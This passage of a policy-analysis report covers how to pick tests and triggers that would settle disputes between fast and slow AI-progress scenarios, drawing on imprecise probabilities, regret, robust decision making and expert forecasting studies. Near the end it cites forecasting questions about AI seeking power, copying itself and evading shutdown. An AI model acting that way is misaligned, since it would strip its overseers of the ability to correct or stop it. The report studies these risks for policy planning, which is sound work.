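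We should then check how much we would learn from each possible outcome. The minimum depends on the nearest ends of the two ranges, which in the first example are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. Seeing the result multiplies the odds of A by at least 0.5 / 0.3, or 1.67. Not seeing it multiplies the odds of B by at least 0.7 / 0.5, or 1.4. Rare, dramatic events often fail this check even when their ranges are far apart, because we learn almost nothing if they don't happen.

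This table compares three tests for a committee whose starting probability for A ranges from 5% to 60%. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) recommends that analysts first set out all the probabilities the evidence allows and then value research across the whole set. The last column applies this method to the likelihoods, for a person who gives A a 20% chance.

| Test | Probability of the result under A | Probability of the result under B | Belief in A after the result | Belief in A without the result | Expected information gain |
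|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges | 50% to 90% | 5% to 30% | 8% to 96% | 0.6% to 52% | 0.020 to 0.44 bits |
| Overlapping ranges | 30% to 80% | 20% to 60% | 3% to 86% | 1% to 72% | 0 to 0.18 bits |
| Rare result | 2% to 10% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 51% to 99.9% | 4.5% to 59.5% | 0.006 to 0.047 bits |

The overlapping test may provide no information at all, since A and B might give the result the same probability.

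The rule can be too strict, because it assumes that any value in A's range can go with any value in B's. Often the same unknown affects both. Suppose the ranges in the overlapping test are wide only because nobody has settled what counts as a "consequential decision". Under a loose definition, the probabilities are 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.33. Under a strict one, they are 0.3 and 0.2, which gives a ratio of 1.5. The result favours A either way, and belief in A would range from 7% to 69% instead of from 3% to 86%. Before discarding a test with overlapping ranges, we should ask why they are wide. In this case, it would also help to fix the definition in advance.

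Bounds also arise when we don't know how two results are related. If two events have probabilities p and q, the probability that both happen is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. Suppose two indicators each have a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B. If they were independent, the likelihood ratio for seeing both would be 9. If we know nothing about how they are related, the probability of seeing both is between 0.2 and 0.6 under A and between 0 and 0.2 under B. The ratio could then be as low as 1, so seeing both may provide no evidence for A over B unless we know something about how the indicators are related.

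### What orderings can tell us

Some people will not give even a range, but will say that a result is more likely under A than under B. That is enough to settle the direction. If a is the probability of the result under A and b is its probability under B, Bayes' rule can be written as

P(A | result) = P(A) × a / (b + (a − b) × P(A))

The denominator is an average of a and b, weighted by how likely we consider the two scenarios. If a is larger than b, it is also larger than this average, so we multiply P(A) by a number greater than 1 and our belief in A rises. This holds for every starting belief except 0 and 100%.

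Analysts can also rank some tests by judging which probabilities are higher, without estimating any of them. Suppose we want to know whether ministries are handing decisions to AI, and we can consult either press reports or an audited public register. If the analyst judges that the register is more likely to reveal the practice if it is happening (higher a) and less likely to produce a false alarm (lower b), the register is the better test whichever result it gives and whatever anyone believes beforehand.

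The method fails when one test has the higher probability under both scenarios. Under both *AI 2027* and the normal technology view, ministries are more likely to hand over decisions within two years of a system's release than within six months. The longer deadline makes the result more likely to appear but less striking if it does, so we need numbers to choose between the deadlines. We also need numbers when one result favours A and another favours B, because we can't tell from orderings alone which is stronger.

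The philosopher James Joyce thinks that comparative judgements like these are what people actually have. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, quotes Joyce as explaining that a believer keeps track of judgements such as "X is more likely than Y", and that the set of probabilities is a formal model of them. On this view, orderings are more basic than ranges, because we construct ranges from them.

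### Results that widen the range either way

Some tests make a belief less precise whatever their outcome. The new range of probabilities contains the old one and extends beyond it. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993.

Suppose everyone on a committee gives a 50% chance to scenario A, in which AI research is speeding up dramatically, and 50% to the alternative, B. A leading AI company may publish its yearly figures on research progress or stay silent. Some members think silence would mean the company was hiding a success, so they give it a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. Others think companies go quiet when they are disappointed, so they give silence a probability of 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B. If the company stays silent, the first group's probability for A rises to 80% and the second group's falls to 20%. If it publishes, the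 first group's falls to 20% and the second group's rises to 80%. Either way, the committee's probability for A goes from exactly 50% to a range of 20% to 80%.

The non-overlap rule prevents dilation. If two likelihood ranges overlap and any value in one can go with any value in the other, some members will treat the result as evidence for A and others as evidence for B. They will also disagree about its absence, so the committee's range stretches at both ends whether or not the result appears. In the table, the overlapping test stretches the original range of 5% to 60% to either 3% to 86% or 1% to 72%, depending on the outcome. Tests with separate ranges can widen the committee's range but can't dilate it, because all the members move in the same direction.

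When a test would cause dilation, it is usually best to work out what the result would mean before looking at it. If we learned that the company always withholds its strongest findings, we could rule out the second group's reading. Silence would then raise everyone's belief in A to 80%, and publication would lower it to 20%.

Dilation also creates a problem for the idea that free evidence is always worth having. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people with exact probabilities who maximise expected value can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before they decide. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the proof doesn't extend to sets of probabilities. In the paper's example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and ten are white, but we don't know how the colours are divided between the urns. Someone picks an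 urn by tossing a fair coin and draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and costs 1 if it is white.

Black has a probability of 50%, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 on average. If we first learn which urn it is, the probability of black dilates to a range of 0 to 100%, because that urn might contain any number of black marbles. The bet is now worth between −1 and 3. A cautious person who judges each option by its lowest expected value would refuse it and get 0. They would therefore pay any amount below 1 not to be told which urn it is.

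Bradley and Steele restate the example for a group. One member is sure that all the black marbles are in the first urn, and another is sure they are in the second. Either would want to know which urn it is if deciding alone. But they know the group will refuse the bet when they disagree, so both prefer that the group doesn't find out. A government panel that follows its most pessimistic member could turn down a free evaluation of an AI system for the same reason, if its members would interpret the result in opposite ways.

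Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, under which we reject an option only if every member of the committee considers some other option better. They prove that this rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes allows them to.

### Whether belief should be a single number

Supporters of imprecise probabilities argue that a single number can't show how much evidence is behind it. Someone who has watched 100 tosses of a coin, about half of them heads, should give heads a probability of about 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the coin might also choose 50%, because they have no reason to favour either side. Joyce represents the first belief by 50% and the second by the range from 0 to 100%. Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the two people would respond differently to new evidence, since a few more tosses would hardly affect the first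 person's belief but could change the second's a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this reply but notes that it doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the familiar coin.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, attacks the decisions to which imprecise beliefs can lead. Suppose your probability for rain tomorrow is between 10% and 80%, and someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other:

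- Bet A costs you $10 if it rains and pays you $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B pays you $15 if it rains and costs you $10 if it doesn't.

If you accept both bets, you are certain to gain $5. Someone with an exact probability for rain would accept Bet A if that probability is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%, so they would always accept at least one. With your range of probabilities, the expected value of Bet A is between −$5 and $12.50, and that of Bet B is between −$7.50 and $10. A permissive rule lets you refuse both and so give up a certain $5, which Elga considers irrational.

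Elga also rejects several ways to repair the rule. One is to bet as if your probability were 45%, the midpoint of the range, but then the evidence would determine exact betting odds, and supporters of imprecision deny that it does. Another is to resolve to accept Bet B whenever you have refused Bet A. But when you are offered Bet B, its possible payoffs are the same as if Bet A had never existed, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

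*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) replies that Elga's standards of rationality are too demanding and that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of choices. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) concedes part of the argument. A cautious person who maximises the lowest expected value can foresee that they will accept Bet B if they accept Bet A and refuse it otherwise, so they accept both and collect the $5. However, Elga points out that this rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, as in the urn example. Defenders of imprecise probabilities therefore face an awkward choice between this rule and a permissive one that lets people pass up a certain gain.

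Roger White's objection, also from 2010, concerns dilation itself. In Topey's version, Mark has no idea whether some claim is true, so his probability for it ranges from 0 to 100%. Jack, who knows the answer, writes the correct word, "true" or "false", on the heads side of a fair coin and the other word on the tails side. He paints the coin so that Mark can't tell which side is heads, and tosses it. If "true" lands face up, the coin has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so Mark's probability for heads spreads from 50% to the full range. The same happens if "false" lands face up. White appeals to the Reflection Principle, by which people who know what they will rationally believe later should believe it now. Mark would then have to give up his 50% probability for heads before the toss, which is absurd because he knows that the coin is fair.

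Joyce answers that Mark will end up in one of two different states that happen to have the same range. The committee members who thought the claim likely will think heads likely if "true" comes up and unlikely if "false" comes up. Topey objects that such differences don't normally matter. If you know that tomorrow you will be 50% confident that Amanda was at a party, you should be 50% confident now, even if you don't know which of your other beliefs about the party will change.

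Topey's objection may succeed as a point about the Reflection Principle, but the difference Joyce describes matters when choosing tests. In the silent company example, the committee's range is 20% to 80% whether or not the company publishes. If we then learn that the company always withholds its strongest findings, the probability of A goes to 80% in one case and 20% in the other. We can't see this from the range alone, so we have to record which members hold which view.

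Honest forecasting is also harder to reward when the forecasts are imprecise. Forecasting tournaments use proper scoring rules, which give people the best expected score when they report what they believe. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a proof that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) works on adapting scoring rules to sets of probabilities, but for now an organiser who wants to reward honesty has a good reason to ask for single numbers.

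### What each side would have us test

Elga and White would assign a single number to each likelihood, however rough, and choose the test with the highest expected information gain. If we are unsure of a likelihood, we can average over the values we consider possible. Joyce and Walley would keep the ranges and accept that the evidence may not determine which test is best.

The two approaches often pick the same test. If we give every value in a range equal weight, the test with separate ranges in the table scores 0.14 bits for a person who gives A a 20% chance, and the overlapping test scores 0.01. They can also disagree sharply, as with these two tests:

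| | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio | Information gain from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.05 to 0.45 | 0.89 to 18 | 0.079 bits |
| Test 2 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 1.1 to 1.8 | 0.011 bits |

Someone who uses single numbers would choose Test 1, which scores about seven times as high. A cautious person who keeps the ranges would choose Test 2, because Test 1 might provide no information. Bradley and Steele's permissive rule allows either choice.

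Test 1 seems clearly better for one person who wants to learn as much as possible, since its ranges barely overlap and the result would probably be strong evidence. The case for Test 2 is better when two hostile camps have to agree beforehand on what a result will mean. The losing side could respond to a Test 2 result only by saying that the evidence is weak, whereas after Test 1 it could point to the overlap and argue that the result supports its own scenario.

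## Choosing tests that would change a decision

A government doesn't need to know which AI scenario is right if it would choose the same policy either way. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection make sense under both *AI 2027* and the normal technology view, so no test result should affect them. A test can be useful only if it bears on a contested policy and its result arrives while the government can still choose. A test that separates the scenarios well can still fail either condition.

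### Decision value of information

Suppose a government must either restrict powerful AI to a few licensed developers or keep it open and build up society's resilience. In scenario A, AI research accelerates as in *AI 2027*. In scenario B, AI develops as a normal technology. This table gives made-up scores out of 100 for how well each policy would turn out in each scenario.

| Policy | Score under A | Score under B |
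|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 60 | 40 |
| Keep open | 0 | 60 |

If the government gives A a 20% chance, restriction has an expected score of 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40, or 44, and openness has 48. Without more evidence, the government would keep AI open.

It could first run the test with the common, modest result from the earlier comparison, which would move its belief in A to either 43% or 11%. If the result appeared, restriction would score 48.6 and openness 34.3, so the government would switch. If it didn't, the government would stay with openness, which would score 53.3. The result has a 28% chance of appearing:

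expected score with the test = 0.28 × 48.6 + 0.72 × 53.3 = 52

The decision value of information is how much learning an answer before choosing is expected to improve the decision. Here it is 52 − 48, or 4 points. Learning for certain which scenario was true would be worth 12 points, because the government could then score 60 in either case.

Suppose that restriction works badly even under A and scores only 20 there. The government should then restrict AI only if its belief in A is above 50%. The test can't raise that belief beyond 43%, so the government will keep AI open whatever the result, and the test has no value for this decision. The rare, dramatic result from the same comparison would raise the belief to 93% and change the policy.

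| | Common, modest result | Rare, dramatic result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0.084 bits | 0.020 bits |
| Decision value if restriction scores 60 under A | 4.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Decision value if restriction scores 20 under A | 0 points | 0.2 points |

An analyst who ranked these tests by information gain would always choose the first, even when it couldn't affect the decision.

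People who disagree about the probability of A can still work out whose choice the test could change. With the original scores, restriction is the better policy if A's probability is above 25%. The result triples the odds of A, and its absence halves them, so the test can change the choice of anyone who puts A between 10% and 40%. Someone at 80% would restrict AI whatever the test showed, and someone at 5% would keep it open. If the two camps hold views like these, the test is useful mainly to undecided officials.

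Even an informative result has no decision value if it comes too late. By Forethought's figures, for example, an observer might need about ten weeks after full automation to tell an explosion in AI research from a fizzle. A government that started drafting a law then would probably finish after the software had changed beyond recognition.

### Regret

We need a probability for each scenario to calculate a decision value, but not to calculate regret. The regret of a policy in a scenario is the best policy's score in that scenario minus the score of the policy we chose. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) explains regret as the answer to "how much better could we have done?"

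In the original table, restriction has a regret of 0 under A and 20 under B. Openness has a regret of 60 under A and 0 under B. A government following the minimax regret rule would choose restriction, because its largest regret is smaller. A government that gave A a 20% chance and maximised its expected score would choose openness.

Minimax regret gives the same answer however improbable A is. This is useful when nobody can defend a probability, but it also lets anyone determine the answer by adding a sufficiently terrible scenario to the list. The climate study applies the rule to a set of rival models of the climate and the economy, which is less open to this abuse. There is no consensus on which model is correct, and the study finds that allowing for this disagreement favours faster emissions cuts.

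A test's decision value equals the expected regret it removes. Without the test, the government keeps AI open and has an expected regret of 0.2 × 60, or 12 points. With the test, it will sometimes make the wrong choice, restricting AI under B or keeping it open under A, and its expected regret is 8 points. The difference is the same 4 points as before.

### Robust decision making

Real policies depend on far more than two scenarios. Robust decision making (RDM), the method Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in their 2003 book, uses a computer model to compare policies in thousands of possible futures. It has five steps:

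1. **Frame the decision.** The participants list the actions available, the uncertainties they can't control, the measures of success and the relationships that connect them.
2. **Run the policies.** The analysts run each candidate policy through the model under many combinations of assumptions. Each combination is one future.
3. **Look for failures.** They search the results for the conditions under which a policy misses its goals.
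4. **Compare the trade-offs.** They might ask how likely those conditions would have to be before another policy became preferable, like the 25% in the example above.
5. **Improve the policies.** They add new actions, often with signposts and prepared responses, and run the analysis again.

The model can help choose a policy even if it can't predict the future accurately. In an early application, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and its main outputs could vary more than tenfold without contradicting the available theory and data. That made it useless as a forecast, but it could still show that combining the tax and subsidies had low regret over a wide range of futures.

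Analysts using RDM usually favour the policy that keeps regret acceptably low in the largest share of futures, so a single extreme future can't determine the choice. However, that share depends on which futures they include. If they run 900 variations on slow diffusion and 100 on rapid takeoff, a policy suited to slow diffusion will look robust.

### Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

The third step is the most useful for choosing tests. In 2010, Ben Bryant and Robert Lempert introduced a technique for it called scenario discovery, in which an algorithm looks for a simple description of the futures where a policy fails.

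The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). As *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) explains, PRIM starts with a box that contains every future and repeatedly peels off a thin slice, so that failures make up a larger share of what remains. The analyst sets how much each peel removes. An alternative, the Classification and Regression Tree, divides all the futures into separate regions. It often describes the failures more accurately, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* demonstrates both on Bryant and Lempert's original data.

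Suppose a government plans to test AI systems for dangerous abilities only after companies release them to the public. Its analysts run this plan through 1,000 futures, and it fails in 200. PRIM then finds a box with two conditions: AI makes AI research at least five times as fast, and companies use new systems internally for at least six months before releasing them. The box contains 180 futures, and the plan fails in 150 of them. Two measures describe how good the box is:

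coverage = failures in the box / all failures = 150 / 200 = 75%

density = failures in the box / all futures in the box = 150 / 180 = 83%

Low coverage would mean the plan often fails for reasons the box leaves out, while low density would mean it often works when both conditions hold. Analysts usually have to trade coverage against density. A tighter box with 100 futures and 95 failures would have a density of 95%, but its coverage would fall to 48%. Analysts also prefer a box with few conditions, because people would struggle to understand or monitor one with ten.

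The government can use the boundary of the box to decide what to measure. How fast businesses adopt AI isn't one of the box's conditions, so a better estimate of it would do little to help the government judge this plan, even though it is one of the best ways to tell *AI 2027* from the normal technology view. The research speed-up is one of the conditions, but the government mainly needs to know whether it is above or below a factor of five. A more precise figure would have almost no value for the decision if the speed-up is certainly between 1.3 and 2, but it might change the plan if the speed-up could be anywhere from 3 to 8.

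Because the box requires both conditions, the government could also check whichever is easier. Firm evidence that companies release their systems within weeks would be reassuring no matter how fast research became. The plan could still fail, as it does in 50 of the 820 futures outside the box (6%).

We shouldn't read these percentages as probabilities. Analysts often spread their futures evenly across the range of each uncertainty, regardless of how likely each value is, so an 83% density doesn't mean the plan has an 83% chance of failing if both conditions hold. Someone who thinks a fivefold speed-up is very unlikely can disregard the counts in the example as a guide to likelihood and still learn from the box which developments would threaten the plan.

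### Uses in AI policy

Few people have applied these methods to AI policy. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, reports finding no computational work of this kind in AI governance. But at least one such study exists, on economic policy. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) simulated 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of futures.

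Sytsma distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over tasks from people, from vertical automation, which improves tasks that machines already do. All the best-performing packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. If the model is right, a government can adopt these incentives without waiting for more evidence. Whether it should also encourage horizontal automation depends mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads by itself, so both are worth measuring. The speed of spread is close to what the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about. The study measures income growth and inequality, so it can't help a government decide whether to restrict AI that might escape control.

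Most other work looks for robust policies without running large numbers of futures:

- Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, work through the budgetary effects of several combinations of faster productivity growth, inequality and job losses. They consider policies that suit different scenarios especially valuable.
- Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* describes a July 2026 workshop at which 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organisations looked for actions worth taking in 2026 under either of two very different futures. Ideas with clearer support included using taxes and public procurement to share AI's wealth, but participants disagreed sharply about financing and about how likely each future was.
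- AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with a policy idea should try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The *AI 2027* team believes that many proposals fail this exercise. It is a cheap way to find a weakness, though a single story can't show how wide a range of conditions would expose it.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) come closer to RDM in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They rate abilities a government might need, such as containing an AI system already in use, against a deliberately varied set of crises. They then rank these abilities under several decision rules. One rule counts the crises in which an ability would help without backfiring, and another uses only the worst crises.

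Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before it knows which crisis is most likely, and a test that shifted the probabilities would be of little use in deciding whether to start either one. The evidence is still limited, because the pilot covers only 13 of 65 abilities and nobody rated any of them more than twice.

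### Signposts, triggers and lead time

A government can also postpone part of a decision and prepare to change course. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) introduced a method for this that planners now use to adapt to climate change. The plan consists of several possible sequences of actions, which planners usually draw like a metro map. Each action continues until it reaches an "adaptation tipping point", where conditions have changed so much that the action no longer meets its objectives (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019, *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*).

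Imagine a flood barrier that will be too low once the sea has risen by 50 cm. Sea level is the signpost, and the planners choose a trigger, the level at which they will start work on a replacement. The trigger has to come early enough:

latest trigger date = date of the critical point − (time to measure + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose the planners need one year to confirm the measurement, four to decide and ten to build. If the sea rises 1 cm a year, it will rise 15 cm in that time, so the trigger can be no higher than 35 cm. If it rises 2 cm a year, the trigger can be no higher than 20 cm.

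AI abilities can grow exponentially, which makes the lead time much more important. Suppose a safety rule has to be in force before AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, reaches 160 hours of skilled human work. The trigger is then

trigger value = critical value / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

The Government Office for Science cites growth in task length that corresponds to a doubling about every three months. A government that needs two months to measure, four to decide and twelve to act has a lead time of 18 months, or six doublings. Its trigger would have to be 160 hours / 2⁶, or 2.5 hours, which AI had already passed by February 2026.

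| Lead time | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 3 months | Trigger if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 2.5 hours | 20 hours |
| 6 months | 40 hours | 80 hours |

A government that drafts the rule and hires the inspectors in advance might cut its lead time to six months. It could then wait until the horizon reached 40 hours, when it would have much better evidence. Preparation therefore helps even people who expect the rule will never be needed, because it lets them delay the expensive step longer. If progress might speed up after the trigger, as *AI 2027* predicts, the calculation should use the shortest plausible doubling time.

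*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) notes that planners have worked to identify signposts, but that it remains unclear how to design a system that detects change in time. Climate planners can at least measure sea level themselves. The LessWrong proposal warns that when everyone involved has a reason to keep information secret, a signpost may become visible only when people have to react. This is a serious problem for monitoring AI research automation, because companies may keep their most capable research systems for internal use.

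### Trip wires and advance commitments

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for governments. One is AI that can complete multiweek software engineering projects on its own, and the other is AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is far off.

They also match the type of trigger to the type of policy. Security measures should respond to AI capabilities measured before release, while help for workers can respond to observed job losses and changes in productivity. Support for research should continue without any trigger. Even the economic measures need early preparation, because expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years.

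Whether AI has passed the 50% trigger depends heavily on how the trigger is defined. At Anthropic, as noted earlier, the share of code that AI wrote was far larger than the share of research and development it completed with only high-level supervision. Other companies may differ, but if the gap is similar elsewhere, one official could announce that AI had passed the trigger while another announced that it was only halfway there.

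Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would use the indicators to organise regular assessments and give people a common vocabulary. However, the history they cite is limited evidence against trip wires, because governments hadn't committed to any response when AI reached those milestones.

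Mengesha and colleagues see more promise in "if-then commitments", which some leading AI developers have adopted voluntarily. The developer names a dangerous ability and the measures it will take if its AI acquires that ability. This settles who will act and how, without requiring a prediction of when the AI will acquire it. A threshold is also easier to agree on before anyone knows who will be affected, because after a test, those who would lose from the response have a reason to argue that the result doesn't count.

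But they also say such commitments can fail because developers' thresholds differ, outsiders can't reliably confirm whether an AI system has crossed one, and competition tends to overcome voluntary restraint. They therefore want governments to be able to verify and enforce them.

These positions are compatible if costlier responses come with weaker commitments. An automatic response is reasonable when it is cheap and reversible, as an outside evaluation within 30 days would be. For something as costly as a licensing system, a government could commit to making a decision by a fixed date, so that officials could still weigh the circumstances but couldn't ignore the result.

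### False alarms and missed warnings

Any trigger can cause a false alarm or fail to give a warning. With the original scores, a false alarm leads the government to restrict AI under B, which has a regret of 20. A missed warning leads it to keep AI open under A, which has a regret of 60. It should act when the expected regret of doing nothing is larger, which happens when

probability of A > 20 / (20 + 60) = 25%

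Suppose the government can choose between an early trigger, when the evidence is still ambiguous, and a late one that leaves enough time to act. The last two columns show the expected regret of following each trigger for people who start with different degrees of belief in A.

| Trigger | Chance of an alarm under A | Chance of an alarm under B | Expected regret at 20% belief | Expected regret at 40% belief |
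|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 40% | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Late | 60% | 5% | 5.6 | 10.2 |

Two officials who agree on the costs and on how reliable both triggers are could still prefer different triggers because they disagree about A. The government could use both, starting cheap preparations at the early trigger and imposing the restrictions at the late one.

The costs are harder to agree on. Sarma and colleagues point out that the harm from too little preparation would be vivid and easy to blame on someone. The harm from excessive precaution is harder to notice, for example when only large companies can afford to follow the rules or when research is never pursued, so officials can easily give it too little weight. Extreme estimates of the harm from a missed warning also give the costs of precaution too little weight, because if a missed warning is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the government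 should act whenever A's probability is above about 1%.

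## Finding tests with experts who disagree

An analyst who works alone can only derive tests from arguments they already understand. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried two ways of getting tests from experts. In one study, its researchers interviewed experts individually, and in another, opponents spent eight weeks looking for tests together. Both studies were about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but the methods would also work for a dispute like the one between *AI 2027* and the normal technology view.

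### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a diagram that links a distant outcome to nearer events. At each event the tree branches, and the branches show how likely the outcome would be if the event happened and if it didn't. McCaslin and colleagues built their trees in interviews of about an hour. Their recipe has six steps:

1. **State the ultimate question.** Theirs was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The expert gives a rough probability.
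2. **Ask for events.** The interviewer picks an early date, such as 2030, and asks what could happen by then that would most raise the expert's probability. The expert must consider each event at least 10% likely. Experts who are already very worried can name reassuring events instead.
3. **Choose one and continue.** The expert picks the best event, or combines several, and estimates how likely it is and what they would believe if it happened. The interviewer then supposes that it has happened and asks about a later date.
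4. **Write resolvable questions.** A separate team turns each event into a question with a clear yes or no answer. The writers look for ways the answer could be "yes" for the wrong reason, and they adjust any threshold that would make the answer almost certain.
5. **Collect conditional forecasts.** Forecasters estimate the chance of a "yes" and the probability they would give the ultimate outcome after one.
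6. **Rank the questions.** The researchers calculate each question's value of information (VOI) as a percentage of the maximum.

The forecasts have to be consistent with each other. For example, someone who gives the outcome a 1% chance can't also say that an event is 20% likely and would raise the outcome's chance to 10%, because the outcome would then have at least a 2% chance (0.2 × 10%). Forecasters often made this mistake at first, so the survey checked for it and asked them to revise their answers.

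### What the interviews produced

The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023, and FRI published the results in August 2024. The 24 interviewees were 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (generalists with an unusually accurate forecasting record). Their ideas led to 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each one in a shortlist.

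One expert had imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of some important part of their own lives and society responds inadequately. The writers turned this into a question about "administrative disempowerment". The answer is "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in any country do at least one of these things:

- freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population, or assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP, for a year
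- keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year

Making the idea measurable also changed it, because the finished question doesn't require an inadequate response. Routine fraud checks might come close to one of the thresholds. The writers noted that UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over suspected financial crime, more than one for every 100 residents. If AI took over such checks and the freezes lasted long enough, the answer could be "yes" even though AI had become no more dangerous.

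McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, theirs were 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This comparison favours the interviews because most of the 13 interview questions had already done well in the one-minute round. The platform questions were popular because they interested users, and nobody had selected them for what they reveal about extinction. The result is good evidence that a deliberate search produces better questions than picking popular ones, but an equally deliberate search without interviews might have done as well.

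The averages also depend heavily on individuals. Administrative disempowerment had the highest average VOI of the 2030 questions, at 3.55% of the maximum, largely because of one superforecaster. This person gave extinction a 0.1% chance and the event a 0.5% chance, but would have raised the chance of extinction to 10% if the event happened. The event therefore accounted for half of their extinction risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and the question scored 25% of the maximum for them. The average for the other seven was about 0.5%.

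McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, with four to six of them rating each question. The two groups valued different questions:

| Event | Superforecasters' average (% of maximum VOI) | Concerned experts' average (% of maximum VOI) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, no AGI exists that also passes tests of alignment | 0.37 | 14.71 |
| By 2070, AI investment is high but safety is neglected | 0.54 | 10.19 |
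| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI because it seeks power | 1.59 | 3.00 |
| By 2030, AI causes administrative disempowerment | 3.55 | 1.26 |
| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 1.37 | 0.18 |
| By 2030, AI buys goods or services on its own on a large scale | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The concerned experts found questions about 2050 and 2070 far more informative than questions about 2030. The later questions averaged 5.9% of the maximum, while the 2030 questions averaged 0.63%. This is a problem for anyone who has to choose a policy soon, because the answers to the most informative questions will come decades too late to guide that choice.

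Several warnings together could have a larger effect. Seven superforecasters considered every combination of four alarming events: administrative disempowerment, feasible extinction-level pathogens, an AI shut down for seeking power, and a million deaths from AI followed by an ineffective response. Their average estimate of the risk was 0.94%. It would fall to 0.3 times that level if none of the four happened and rise to about 10% if all four did, which is still below the concerned experts' existing estimate of 16.8%.

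### Opponents looking for tests together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues organised one in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a forum and in one-to-one video calls every two weeks. In each call, both people summarised the other's view before looking for cruxes.

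The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers picked 33 for forecasters to consider for about ten minutes each and four to consider for about an hour each. Each forecaster estimated how likely an event was and how it would change their probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which the study defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

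The debate changed neither side's estimates much. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Members of both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed.

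### Convergent and divergent cruxes

A convergent crux is a question whose answer should bring two people closer on average, so its value of discrimination (VOD) is positive. The strongest one in the study was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. This question, in either its ten-minute or one-hour version, was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

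The numbers for the median pair, who appear in the study as Blake and Yael, show how small the effect is:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, at present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, after such a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
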